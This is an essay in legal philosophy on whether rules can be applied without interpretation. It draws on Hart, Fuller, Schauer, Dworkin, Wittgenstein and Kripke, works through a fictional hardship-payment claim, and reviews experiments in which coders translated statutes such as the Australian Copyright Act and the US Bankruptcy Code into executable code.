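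In an earlier article, *Formalism*, Schauer (1988) distinguished three things Fuller might mean. The first is that a legal system worthy of the name lets officials escape absurd results, and the second is that it requires them to read rules in the light of their purpose. Both claims are about what officials should do with the literal answer, so in making either one Fuller would concede that there is one. The third is that words have no meaning apart from the speaker's purpose. Schauer rejects this because an English speaker can understand most of an Australian newspaper from 1827 while knowing little about its background. He seems to be right about language. But Fuller could give up the claim about language and still hold that an official's confidence that a case is clear often comes from her sense of the rule's purpose.

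Ms A's scheme can produce cases like Fuller's. Suppose a court has ordered a man out of his house because he hit his wife. He cannot get in, so he has lost the use of his home even on the narrow reading, and a program with that definition would return true. Many officers would hesitate over his case but not over a family whose house had burned down. Fuller would say this is because any aim the scheme might have would include the family.

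The income limit can also be read by its purpose. Suppose a woman who normally earns 300 a week receives 600 in one week because her employer paid the previous week's wages late. If the officer counts that week's pay as her income, she is over the limit of 450 and is excluded. An officer who is uneasy about that result is thinking about what an income limit is for. If Fuller is right, an agency that sorts claims into clear and unclear ones has already made a judgment about purpose, even if nobody there remembers making it.

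### Which purpose

Officials can leave a rule's purpose vague only while every plausible purpose supports the same decision. Quiet and safety are both reasons to keep a car out of the park, but only safety is a reason to keep out an electric cart that is silent and fast. Suppose that the guidance for Ms A's scheme also reserves the fund for sudden disasters and leaves medical needs to the health service. The aim of keeping people safe favours paying her, the aim of reserving the fund counts against it, and the guidance does not rank them. The rule's income limit and ceiling show that its drafters were balancing several aims, because a scheme devoted only to safety would have neither.

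The officer also has to decide how broadly to state an aim. If the payment exists to replace lost shelter, Ms A's claim fails, because she still has shelter. If it exists to relieve severe need, her claim succeeds, but so does that of a person in a usable home who cannot afford food, and the condition about the home becomes redundant. An intermediate aim is to keep people safe when they cannot live at home. This explains why the drafters required the loss of a home and why they wrote "use" rather than "possession". It is a good argument for the wider reading, though an officer who gives more weight to the health service's role could still reasonably reject it.

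Schauer (1991) explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that the justification behind a rule rests on a deeper justification, which may rest on another. An official who stops at the first asks whether the decision serves one particular aim. If she looks behind every aim, she ends up asking what would be best all things considered, and the rule no longer limits her.

Hart and Fuller seem to have considered purpose at different levels. According to Schauer, Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system could use a rule's purpose, as well as its wording, to identify the core cases. But he did not go beyond the purpose of the particular rule. Fuller believed that law as a whole had a purpose, the reasonable regulation of human conduct, and that officials should avoid frustrating it. They still disagreed about whether reading rules by their purpose is essential to law or only an option that some legal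 systems take.

The officer also has to choose between the aims the drafters actually had and the aim a reasonable person would see in the rule. Fuller had the reasonable person's reading in mind, while Aristotle's question about the absent legislator is closer to asking what the drafters intended. Ms A's result could differ between the two approaches if, for example, the officer found a memo in which the drafters discussed only fires and floods.

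### Following a rule against its purpose

If purposes are this hard to determine, officials may sometimes do better to follow a rule's words. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer gives the fullest defence of this option in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). He describes a rule as a generalisation that serves some background aim. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its aim does not call for, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its aim does call for. A minimum driving age of sixteen, which aims to have only responsible people on the road, is both, because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly and allows some adults who do not. DeCew, reviewing the book, notes that Schauer does not regard this misfit as a defect, only as a reason to ask whether to keep or revise the rule.

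An official can treat a generalisation as a rule of thumb and follow its purpose instead whenever the two conflict. She can also count the generalisation as a reason for her decision even when applying it doesn't serve that purpose, and Schauer says she has a rule in the full sense only if she does this. Other officials take a position between these two, deciding each case on its merits but counting the value of having a rule among those merits.

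Under the income limit, a claimant who earns 440 and has large savings passes, and the man on 451 with no savings fails. An officer can understand the limit and apply it while knowing that both results are wrong given the scheme's aim. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a statute that required people to file a document before 31 December. The claimants had filed on that day. Schauer calls the deadline obviously misdrafted, but the Court held them to it. A program that compared the two dates would have reached the same result, but unlike the Court, it could not have considered another.

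Schauer defends such results because he does not want judges, bureaucrats or police officers to change a rule whenever they think, perhaps wrongly, that they can improve on it. Sunstein (1999), in *Must Formalism Be Defended Empirically?*, treats this as a question of fact. He argues that courts should read statutes literally or by their purpose depending on which approach minimises the total burden of decisions and errors, and that this depends on how well courts and legislatures perform. A benefits office could apply the same reasoning. When newly trained staff apply tens of thousands of income tests, a strict limit may well do less harm than case-by-case exceptions. An exception is easier to justify for claims like Ms A's, because they are rare, a mistake could kill her, and an hour of an officer's time is a small burden by comparison.

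Departing from a rule's wording to serve its purpose can narrow the rule or extend it. Schauer says that letting the guide dog into the restaurant seems to take less authority than extending the ban to pigs, but he warns that this depends on which mistakes one thinks are worse. In Ms A's scheme, it is hard to call either kind of departure cautious. An officer who pays the man on 451 spends money that the rule does not let her spend. An officer who reads an unwritten exception into "lost the use of his home" to turn away the man whom the court ordered out denies payment to a claimant who meets the stated condition.

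Under Schauer's account, an agency can therefore treat the income condition separately. Using a program to apply the limit to the man on 451 is not a misreading of the rule, because the people who installed the program, or the legislature behind them, chose to treat the limit as fixed and are responsible for that choice. Ms A's flat is different because the rule's wording gives no clear answer, so the officer cannot settle the question by applying the wording strictly.

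### Interpretation in every case

Dworkin would not accept that officials can set clear cases aside like this. One of his main examples is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather and stood to inherit under the grandfather's will. Both the majority and the dissent thought that New York's statute on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the property. The majority refused him because nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin concluded that officials who apply law are always interpreting it. On his view, they look for the reading that fits the existing law and makes it the best it can be, and in a clear case that reading is obvious.

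In Schauer's reconstruction of the argument, *Riggs* was an easy case before the court decided it, and Palmer should have won. If a principle outside the statute can overturn an easy case, nobody can know that a rule's result will stand until they have checked it against all such principles. Every case therefore requires this check, even though it usually changes nothing.

Suppose a man on a low income burns down his own house and applies to Ms A's scheme. He has lost the use of his home and could well be in exceptional hardship. The rule says the officer "may" pay, so she could refuse him, but she would probably look for a way to refuse even if payment were compulsory. Dworkin could then say that when she paid the family last week after their fire, she had already judged that nothing about their claim resembled his. On that view, every income test would also rest on an unstated judgment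 that nothing in the claim makes it wrong to rely on the income figure.

This is questionable as a description of what judges do. Schauer reports that *Riggs* was a minority view for a long time, and that a significant number of courts let unworthy heirs inherit, including some who had killed the person who left the property. Judges also often apply a rule while making clear that they dislike the result. If Dworkin were right, all these decisions would be mistakes, but most lawyers don't think they are. Schauer proposes instead that American judges treat a rule as a presumption, which they follow unless they have a very strong reason not to.

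### Noticing an exception

Dworkin's objection seems to apply to a presumption too, since the officer cannot know that there is no strong reason to depart from the rule unless she looks for one. Schauer tentatively replies that she needs only a "peek", and follows the rule unless such a reason is obvious. Hart had made a similar point about promises. Others will excuse a person who breaks a promise to visit a friend in order to look after somebody who is dangerously ill, but this does not mean that there was no rule about keeping promises, or that people are free to reconsider every promise from scratch. Hart also notes that people stop at a red light without thinking about the rule, though they would cite it if anyone challenged them.

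This is a good answer to the claim that officials consult the purpose every time. An officer on her fiftieth flood claim of the month does not ask herself what the scheme is for. But she would stop at a police report of arson only because she already has a fair idea of the scheme's purpose. Someone without that idea could read the same report and move on to the payslip. Her knowledge of the purpose affects what she notices even when she does not deliberately consult it. Fuller could accept nearly all of this, since he too thought that people recognise clear cases without thinking.

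A program that compares 412 with 450 uses no other information about the claim. Programmers can make it test for listed exceptions, such as arson or late wages, but Hart's point about foresight applies to the list too. To catch unlisted exceptions, the agency needs a person to look at the claim and see enough of the file to notice anything odd. She would not learn about Ms A's oxygen from an income figure and two ticked boxes. Schauer offers no evidence about how often officers catch such exceptions in a quick look, and a tired officer may miss many of them.

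The agency could also ask the legislature to declare that the income limit of 450 has no exceptions, even when wages arrive late. Nobody would then need to consider the limit's purpose when applying it, but some claimants would get results that the legislators themselves regretted. To that extent Hart and Schauer are right that clear cases can be separated from the rest. Somebody still has to judge whether such a strict limit serves the scheme well enough, as Fuller and Dworkin would insist, but they can do so once for all claimants. Nobody has made a comparable decision about "lost the use of her home", and anyone who did would first have to say what the phrase means for a person in Ms A's position.

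## Whether a rule can be applied without being interpreted

If the legislature amended Ms A's rule to specify that a person loses the use of her home when she can no longer live there safely, the officer would still have to decide whether Ms A can live safely in her flat. If the ministry then issued guidance that a home is unsafe when staying there puts the occupant's life at immediate risk, the officer would have to decide whether staying in a flat without power poses that risk to a woman who needs oxygen. Each addition makes the decision easier, but the officer still has to decide whether the new wording applies to the flat.

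A well-known philosophical argument extends this difficulty to every rule, including the income limit. If nobody can apply a rule without interpreting it, an agency cannot leave all the interpreting to its officers and have a program only apply the rules.

### The regress

The argument has four steps:

1. To apply a rule to a case, a person must first interpret it.
2. An interpretation is a further rule, which states how to apply the first one.
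3. The further rule is no help until the person applies it.
4. So she must first interpret the further rule, which gives her a third rule to interpret, and so on without end.

If this argument is right, nobody ever applies a rule. Yet officers seem to apply rules every day, for example when they pay a family whose house has burned down. Either one of the steps is false or officers only appear to be applying rules. The third step is hard to deny, because guidance that nobody uses settles nothing, and most of the dispute is about the first.

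Immanuel Kant gave an early version of the argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, he defined judgment as the capacity to tell whether something falls under a given rule. Kant argued that logic cannot provide rules for using this capacity, because applying those rules would also require judgment. He concluded that judgment is a talent that can be practised but not taught. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them, either because he lacks the talent or because he has not worked through enough examples.

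Judgment in Kant's sense includes recognising a document as a payslip as well as weighing how severe someone's hardship is. On Kant's view, new officers who had the whole manual would still have to practise on files.

Ludwig Wittgenstein returned to the problem in sections 185 to 201 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to write number series and tests him on "add 2" with numbers up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1,000, the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. He does not see the mistake and insists that he is going on in the same way. Repeating the earlier examples will not help, because they also fit the instruction as he understood it, which was to add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000 and so on. Wittgenstein compares him to a person who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

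The teacher can explain the order in other words, but the pupil may interpret those words in his own way too. In section 198 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that an interpretation cannot support what it interprets. He states the resulting paradox in section 201. If any action can be made to agree with a rule under some interpretation, it can also be made to conflict with the rule under another, and then it means nothing to say that anyone followed the rule or broke it.

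### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument out of these passages in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), though he did not endorse it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that people ordinarily assume that what they meant by "plus" in the past determines how they ought to use the word now. Kripke's sceptic asks what that past meaning consisted in.

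Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

```
x quus y = x + y    if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5        otherwise
```

Plus and quus both give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5. Every sum she has done fits both functions, so if she meant quus and wants to go on as before, she should now answer 5.

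Kripke admits the suggestion is crazy, but he thinks some fact about her must show that it is false. The sceptic grants her perfect memory and full access to her own mind. She might say she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant something equally odd that agrees with counting only for small heaps.

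She might instead point to how she is disposed to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with this. Addition covers numbers too large for any brain to handle, but she has no disposition to answer for those numbers. Some people who mean addition are disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry and answering 28 to 19 plus 19. And a disposition determines only what she *would* answer, when the question was what she *should* answer.

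The sceptic concludes that no fact about her settles what she meant, and that the same is true of everyone else. In the solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, other people may still say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough. Such judgments are useful, for example, when they choose a grocer to trust with adding up a bill. But the community needs a standard for what counts as agreement, and it is hard to see how it could follow that standard if no fact about anyone settles what any standard requires.

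The sceptic could apply the same argument to Ms A's office. Suppose nobody there has ever assessed an income of exactly 412. Perhaps the staff have always used "at most" to mean a relation that matches the ordinary one for every figure they have seen but excludes 412. All their old files fit this reading, so on the sceptic's argument nothing in them shows that Ms A passes.

No officer would take the sceptic's doubt seriously, unlike the dispute over "use". Competent officers who know all the facts can disagree about whether an intact flat is a lost home, but not about 412. The doubt also applies equally to every word in the rule, so it can't help an agency decide which conditions to encode.

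### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Wittgenstein thought the paradox rested on a misunderstanding. In section 201, he says there is "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*", which people show in what they call following the rule or going against it in actual cases. He suggests using the word "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. In his example, a traveller can go by a signpost without a second sign to explain it, because people regularly use signposts in a certain way.

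Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who wrote a long commentary on the *Investigations*, developed this reply against Kripke in the 1980s. They deny that there is a gap between a rule and its applications for an interpretation to fill. On their account, understanding a rule is an ability to use it, and understanding "add 2" includes knowing that 1,002 comes after 1,000. A pupil who writes 1,004 and sees nothing wrong has not understood the instruction. It would be odd to say that he has grasped it but still needs to discover what it requires at that point.

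John McDowell (1984) objects that Kripke kept the assumption Wittgenstein wanted people to drop, which is that whatever a person has in mind must be interpreted before it can determine what agrees with it and what does not. McDowell thinks no paradox remains without that assumption.

This is probably the best way out of the regress, but it leaves a good deal unexplained. One can accept that nobody interprets the plus sign and still ask what makes 125 the right answer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Paul Boghossian (2012) raises a different difficulty. He argues that for a rule to guide someone, she must infer what it requires in the case before her, and that inferring is itself a way of following rules, so the regress starts again. Alexander Miller replies that a person with the right training goes from the rule to its application without a separate inference. That seems true of an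 officer comparing two incomes, but it mostly describes what she does, and Boghossian asked how that is possible.

### The same argument in law

Andrei Marmor brought the argument into legal theory in *Interpretation and Legal Theory* (1992) and used it against Dworkin's claim that officials interpret the law in every case. Marmor defines interpretation as attributing a meaning to something, and he argues that people usually understand and apply a rule without doing this. Timothy Endicott, replying in 1994, agreed that not every application involves interpretation, but he thought a less ambitious account of interpretation would make better use of Wittgenstein.

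Endicott notices that "interpret" and "understand" differ in grammar. An officer can say that she was interpreting the phrase when the phone rang, but not that she was understanding it. Interpreting is something people do at a particular time, whereas understanding a rule is an ability they have.

He also points out that Wittgenstein uses "interpretation" in a narrow, technical sense. If somebody asks for a jack, a colleague may work out that he wants the telephone connector and not the ship's flag. The colleague has interpreted the request, perhaps without putting it into other words. This also casts doubt on the second step of the regress, since an interpretation can be a choice between readings and need not produce a further rule. Ms A's officer could decide in much the same way that "use" includes being able to live in the flat.

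The regress argument shows that interpretation has to stop somewhere, but not that an official can apply a statute without interpreting it. She could interpret every statute once and then apply the result without interpreting that. Marmor and Endicott therefore need another reason for thinking that in easy cases she can apply the words of the statute directly. They have a fairly good one for the income limit. The officer has no second reading of "at most 450" to choose from, and if she tried to interpret it she would probably arrive at "not more than 450", which is no easier to apply.

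The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* rejects the idea that interpretation happens only when the answer isn't obvious. It argues that theories of legal interpretation are meant for easy questions as well as hard ones, and that leaving out the easy ones would be like excluding well-understood reactions from chemistry. This is reasonable for theories, since a theory of what makes legal answers right should also explain why 412 passes. But it doesn't follow that the officer interprets anything when she passes it, just as a cook who boils an egg isn't doing chemistry even though chemists can explain the reactions involved.

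Part of this disagreement is therefore about what "interpretation" means. But Dworkin also holds that an easy answer is right only if no principle defeats it. The regress argument does not address this claim, because it is about how people get from a rule to an action, not which considerations make the action lawful.

### Whether a program follows the income limit

The officer learned to apply "at most 450" at school and at work, where other people corrected her. A program has not learned this way, and some philosophers deny that it follows rules at all. In *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis*, Shanker (1987) argues that a device can behave in accordance with a rule without following it.

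Shanker's *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (2002) develops the argument through two of Wittgenstein's thought experiments. In one, an animal walks over the keys of a calculating machine that came into existence by accident, and the machine produces the product of 25 and 20. In the other, people find calculating machines in nature but cannot open the cases. They use the machines to make predictions, and for them pressing the keys is an experiment. The machines give correct results, but Wittgenstein hesitates to call this calculation, because mathematical signs get their meaning from their use outside mathematics. Shanker's example is an investor with 25 shares at 20 dollars each. If someone asks her why she has 500 dollars invested, she cites the multiplication to justify it rather than counting the certificates.

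*What Does "Computing" Mean?*, an essay on Shanker's article, lists what he thinks separates following a rule from mere regularity. Someone who follows a rule can use it to instruct others, to justify and explain what she did, and to correct mistakes. Ms A's officer can cite the limit to a claimant she has refused, and if she types 4,120 by accident, she can recognise the mistake. A bored clerk who gives the figures no thought can do the same, since he still knows what the limit is and could defend his result. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, traces this point to Shanker's distinction between mechanically following a rule and following a mechanical rule.

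Suppose a program adds a claimant's two part-time wages, 219 and 239, but never carries a digit. It produces 448 instead of 458 and passes the claimant, who is over the limit. Its circuits have done what their physical state caused them to do, but people call 448 an error because they installed the program to add. Wittgenstein warns in section 193 that people talk as if a machine's future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts may bend or melt. Kripke similarly argues that before a machine could fix the meaning of "plus", someone would have to say which of its outputs are malfunctions.

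Functionalists, who define a mental state or ability by the role it plays, reply that following a rule is just reliably acting in accordance with it, as long as that includes correcting errors. *What Does "Computing" Mean?* finds a related answer in Turing. If a device meets the behavioural standards people use to judge that a human computer is calculating, nobody has grounds for refusing in advance to say that the device calculates. A better program could add the wages by two methods, detect that 448 and 458 differ, stop, and print the provision it was applying. Shanker could object that this only adds more mechanism. A functionalist would answer that the clerk's brain is also a mechanism, and that he learned his checking habits from his supervisor.

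Jared Warren (2020) defends a similar account of what people mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a speaker means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal when nothing interferes with her thinking, as drink or exhaustion might. Her disposition is stable if the proportion of answers other than the sum tends towards zero as she faces more questions. The entry objects that the same pattern would fit someone who means a function like quus and keeps getting it wrong. Warren could exclude her by adding that people in normal situations mean addition, but that would assume what he set out to explain.

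This objection is serious, but it applies to clerks as much as to programs. If reliable answers and corrections are enough for a clerk, there is little reason to demand more of a program. Anyone who does demand more has to say what the clerk adds, and Wittgenstein's followers usually mention training and a shared practice. *Robots and Rule-following* (2004) attributes to Wittgenstein the view that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. This condition is demanding, but it does not obviously exclude every machine.

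Beran (2014), in *Wittgensteinian Perspectives on the Turing Test*, is cautious for a similar reason. He compares conversing machines to parrots. People say that a parrot speaks, but they would not say it tells stories unless it made sense to ask it to sum up the plot or continue later. Beran concludes that such considerations make it problematic to call a successful chatbot a thinking entity without qualification, but not wrong once and for all. Penco is more optimistic. He takes Wittgenstein's remark that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate" as approval of Turing's comparison with a person working from a table of rules. Shanker reads the same remark as criticism, and it is too short to settle much.

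Shanker seems to be right about the single line of code that compares 412 with 450. The line cannot justify its result or recognise a mistake, and saying that it "follows" the rule adds nothing. An agency can still use it if somebody in the office knows the rule and can tell when the output is wrong, because the line then only has to act in accordance with the rule. An office that buys a program whose workings nobody there can inspect or check is closer to the people with the sealed machines.

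### Sorting the claims

If Wittgenstein's defenders are right, an officer can apply a rule without interpreting it. Their argument does not, however, give an agency a way to identify which claims need no interpretation. If the agency sends a claim to an officer whenever the rule's wording is unclear on the facts, somebody has to judge whether it is unclear, and Kant's point about rules for judgment applies to this instruction as well. A fixed test, such as sending on every claim in which the building is undamaged, would avoid that judgment, but it would miss the claim of the man who burned down his own house, because his building is damaged.

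Applying a rule without interpreting it is not always mechanical. The immigration judge in the asthma case needed evaluative judgment to apply a phrase whose meaning was already settled, while comparing 412 with 450 takes only subtraction.

A separate question is whether a person has to do the parts that a comparison cannot. The reply to the regress relies on an ability that people acquire by training and show in practice, but it does not establish that only people could have that ability. Even a very simple program can give the right answer on a disputed phrase. If the wider reading is correct, a program that always treated an unlivable flat as a lost home would be right about Ms A. But somebody would have chosen that reading before she applied, perhaps while writing the code.

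## Turning legislation into code

In the program for Ms A's claim, `lost_use_of_home` was only a label, and the officer had to enter true or false for it. An agency with thousands of claims may not want each officer to decide separately what the phrase means, and may ask a programmer to define it. The programmer needs a condition that a computer can check, but the rule does not provide one.

### Three encodings of one phrase

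Suppose that three programmers each write a definition for the fictitious scheme:

```
1.  lost_use_of_home(Person) if
        lives_in(Person, Dwelling)
        and evacuation_order(Dwelling)

2.  lost_use_of_home(Person) if
        lives_in(Person, Dwelling)
        and certified_uninhabitable(Dwelling)

3.  lost_use_of_home(Person) if
        answered_yes(Person, "Have you lost the use of your home?")
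```

The first program searches a register of evacuation orders. The second looks for a certificate from a housing inspector, who examines the building, its wiring and its pipes. The third accepts whatever the applicant ticked on the form.

Nobody has ordered Ms A to leave her building. An inspector would not certify the flat as uninhabitable, because the building is sound and the supplier cut off the power from outside. But Ms A would tick "yes", since she cannot live there without her oxygen equipment. If the officer accepts the hardship and chooses 300, as before, the first two programs refuse the payment and the third allows it. All three compare 412 with 450 correctly and apply their own definitions correctly, so a tester who checked each program against its specification would find no bug.

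The definitions also give different answers for other claimants:

| Claimant | Evacuation order | Certificate | Own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A | No | No | Yes |
| A family whose house burned down overnight | No | Yes | Yes |
| The man whom a court ordered out of his house | No | No | Yes |
| A tenant who had to leave for an afternoon after a gas leak | Yes | No | Probably no |

The first definition excludes even the family, because they left their burning house without being ordered to. The second is better, but a certificate describes a dwelling, not the person who lives in it. If the inspector's form had a box for the electricity supply, Ms A would meet the definition, but so would a healthy neighbour whose power was off. The third leaves interpretation to the applicants. Someone in Ms A's position might think the question was about fires and floods and tick "no".

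Each programmer could defend the choice. An agency can check orders and certificates, while a form that accepts every "yes" invites false claims. These good reasons concern fraud and cost rather than the meaning of "use", yet they would still decide Ms A's claim. The decision still depends on interpreting the phrase, but the programmer does this months before the program runs.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

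Real encoders also diverge, even with similar training. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from late 2020 in which three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on a larger encoding project, encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act 1968. They used Turnip, a language of if-then rules in which one rule can override another and a coder can mark a conclusion as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. Coders must first define "atoms", the basic statements that can be true or false.

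In the first week, the coders worked alone for up to seven and a half hours on four exceptions that allow fair dealing with copyright material, for example to report the news. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key atoms, then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and how people infringe it.

To measure similarity, Witt and colleagues divided the number of atoms that each pair of coders had in common by the average number the two had written. They did the same for rules. In the first week, the average similarity was 4.27 per cent for atoms and zero for rules. In the second week, it was 57.64 per cent for atoms but only 1.01 per cent for rules.

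These figures exaggerate the disagreement because they come from comparing strings of characters. Two coders appeared to disagree if they gave the same condition different names or reached the same result in different ways. For example, one coder wrote "other than a computer program" into the main rule as a condition, while another wrote a separate rule for computer programs that overrode the main one.

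The researchers then validated the code by standardising names and tenses, removing words such as "the" and repairing rules that would not run. This raised the similarity of the rules to 16.85 per cent in the first week and 38.72 per cent in the second, and that of the atoms to 39.62 and 84.86 per cent. The meeting probably helped, but the experiment had three coders and used different sections each week, so it cannot show by how much.

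Some of the remaining differences were about the law. Section 40 of the Act allows fair dealing for the purpose of "research or study". One coder made this a single atom, while another used eight, separating research from study. In *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* (1990), an Australian court asked separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study, so Witt and colleagues consider the finer version closer to the law. Someone using the single atom could still get the right answer, since either purpose is enough, but would have to know to ask two questions.

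The same section lists five matters that a decision maker must consider when judging whether a dealing is fair. Two coders marked them as obligations and the third did not. In the versions that Witt and colleagues print, only one coder included how much of the work a person had copied. The other two left it out, and an omission they share does not reduce the measured similarity between their versions.

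Validation in this sense only checks that the code follows the conventions of the language and the project. Witt and colleagues recommend a further step, "legal alignment", in which the team compares the code with the statute's text, context and purpose and with court decisions. Even then, the Australian courts cannot approve an encoding in advance, because they decide only actual disputes. The coders marked vague phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment" with an asterisk and a note that a person had to interpret them. This has much the same effect as asking Ms A's officer to enter true or false.

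### A hardship test in code

Encoders used to regard their work largely as literal translation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who encoded an Australian statute on financial products, report that recent research has begun to question this view. Many encoders still seem to hold it.

For *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) recorded fifteen teams turning a provision of the US Bankruptcy Code into software. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each had up to five hours to build a web tool that would ask people about their debts and predict whether the provision applied to them. Under this provision, bankruptcy does not cancel debts for fraud or domestic support, such as child support. It also does not cancel student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

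The researchers chose this passage partly because courts agree that it requires each kind of debt to be considered separately. Yet only two of the fifteen tools, one from each type of team, gave correct advice on all three kinds. Several teams thought that people could escape a debt for fraud by enrolling as students. Other teams' tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so they never reached the student loan. The law students mostly seemed to understand the structure, but the outlines and flowcharts they gave their partners often didn't specify what should happen to a person with two kinds of debt.

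"Undue hardship" is closer to the problem in Ms A's claim. Most American appeals courts ask whether the debtor could keep up a minimal standard of living while repaying, whether the debtor's situation is likely to last, and whether the debtor has tried in good faith to repay. The others consider all the circumstances. None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised the phrase as legally ambiguous. Six asked users whether it applied to them, as the third encoding does with Ms A. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one dropped the phrase and treated every student loan as a debt that bankruptcy cannot cancel.

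The law students saw the ambiguity. Five of the six mixed teams wanted conditions that a computer could check, and the ones they found were stricter than the courts' tests, much as the evacuation order is stricter than the law for Ms A. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One team asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, whereas judges have allowed debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet. The sixth team told users with student loans to see a lawyer.

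Afterwards, 16 of the 19 computer scientists and 4 of the 6 law students said they would put their tool on a website that gives legal advice. The researchers also asked whether court clerks without legal training could record the tool's output as the official outcome of a case. Fifteen computer scientists said yes, but none of the law students did. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law with their partners at length both said no.

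The participants were mostly students working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with long timetables and experienced staff. They think the conditions were closer to those of a legal hackathon or a non-profit project. The participants' confidence is still worrying, because most of those who expressed it had built a tool that gave wrong or incomplete advice.

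### Whether agreement shows a correct reading

Two experiments from 2025 had more encouraging results. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which coders combine a sentence's subject, verb and object into an atom, then identify any obligations and permissions, and finally write an if-then rule. Two groups of four law students in Dhaka applied the method to almost the same copyright sections as the Australian coders. The researchers trained and monitored the students on the sections about the nature and infringement of copyright, then left them to encode the exceptions independently.

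The table shows how similar the encodings were in both experiments, in per cent. The second figure in each cell is the similarity after the researchers cleaned the code or matched items that differed only in wording.

| Experiment | Conditions | Atoms | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues | Working alone | 4.27 → 39.62 | 0 → 16.85 |
| Witt and colleagues | After agreeing on key atoms | 57.64 → 84.86 | 1.01 → 38.72 |
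| Bhuiyan and colleagues | Working independently | 46.83 → 58.22 | 18.05 → 37.5 |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues | With monitoring | 88.9 → 97.53 | 86.7 → 97.33 |

The students who worked independently had 37.5 per cent of their rules in common after matching, about twice the figure for the Australian coders on nearly the same sections. The comparison is rough, because the Australian team mainly tidied names and syntax, whereas Bhuiyan and colleagues matched rules by meaning. Similarity reached around 97 per cent only with monitoring, and sharing supervisors could lead two groups to agree for reasons other than the text. The monitored work also covered different sections, so monitoring may not explain the whole gap.

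In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) tested what the code did rather than how similar it looked. They taught a logical language to about thirty people, mostly jurists, and kept the fourteen who completed a trial encoding correctly. Each participant encoded seven short legal texts, which took about two hours a page, and corrected their work after exchanging it with others. The participants then encoded scenarios whose legal consequences the experimenters had already identified, and another team ran the tests.

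The average error rate was 6 per cent, and Cristani and colleagues conclude that legal coding is reliable. They also admit that their procedure biased the figure. They had the same people encode both the law and the scenarios, and they expect more errors if different people encoded each. Selecting coders who had already succeeded probably lowered the rate too.

Testing outcomes is still the better approach, since two encodings that look nothing alike can both be right. But somebody has to know the right outcome for each scenario. If the testers of Ms A's scheme thought only of fires and floods, the definition based on certificates would pass every test.

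Agreement among coders is weak evidence that a reading is correct. If many lawyers working separately read a text the same way, it is probably not very ambiguous, but their agreement counts for much less if they settled the terms beforehand or learned from the same teacher. Even when every coder agrees, a tribunal may reject their reading. The officials behind the pension for married women presumably agreed about what they meant by "substantial", and the tribunal read it differently.

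*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a stronger test. It compares encoded rules with independent records of real outcomes, such as insurers' decisions, rather than with other encodings or an agency's own code, so it can reveal a mistake that all the coders share. With a discretionary benefit, however, the records show what officers did, which may not be what the law required. If the office has always refused people whose homes were intact, its files will support the narrow reading until someone like Ms A appeals.

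### The strike zone

These experiments all used legal texts with some vague or tangled wording, but even a rule about measurements can take years to automate. Major League Baseball needed seven years of trials to automate its rule for calling strikes. A pitch that the batter lets go by is a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone. The rulebook defines this as the space over home plate between a point just below the batter's kneecap and the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, when he is ready to swing. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, interviewed league executives and fans to find out why automating the rule took so long.

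The automated system uses a different zone, which runs from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's standing height. For a player who is 180 cm tall, it starts at 48.6 cm and ends at 96.3 cm, however low he crouches. It is also a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, whereas the rulebook zone is a solid with depth.

The league had a reason for each change. It tried to measure the batter's stance in 2023 but worried that the data were unreliable, partly because the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder. It tested upper limits from 51 to 56 per cent and watched how they affected strikeouts and walks, because fans want more action. It gave up the solid zone after players complained about curveballs that clipped the zone as they dropped. These pitches were strikes under the rulebook, but umpires rarely called them that way.

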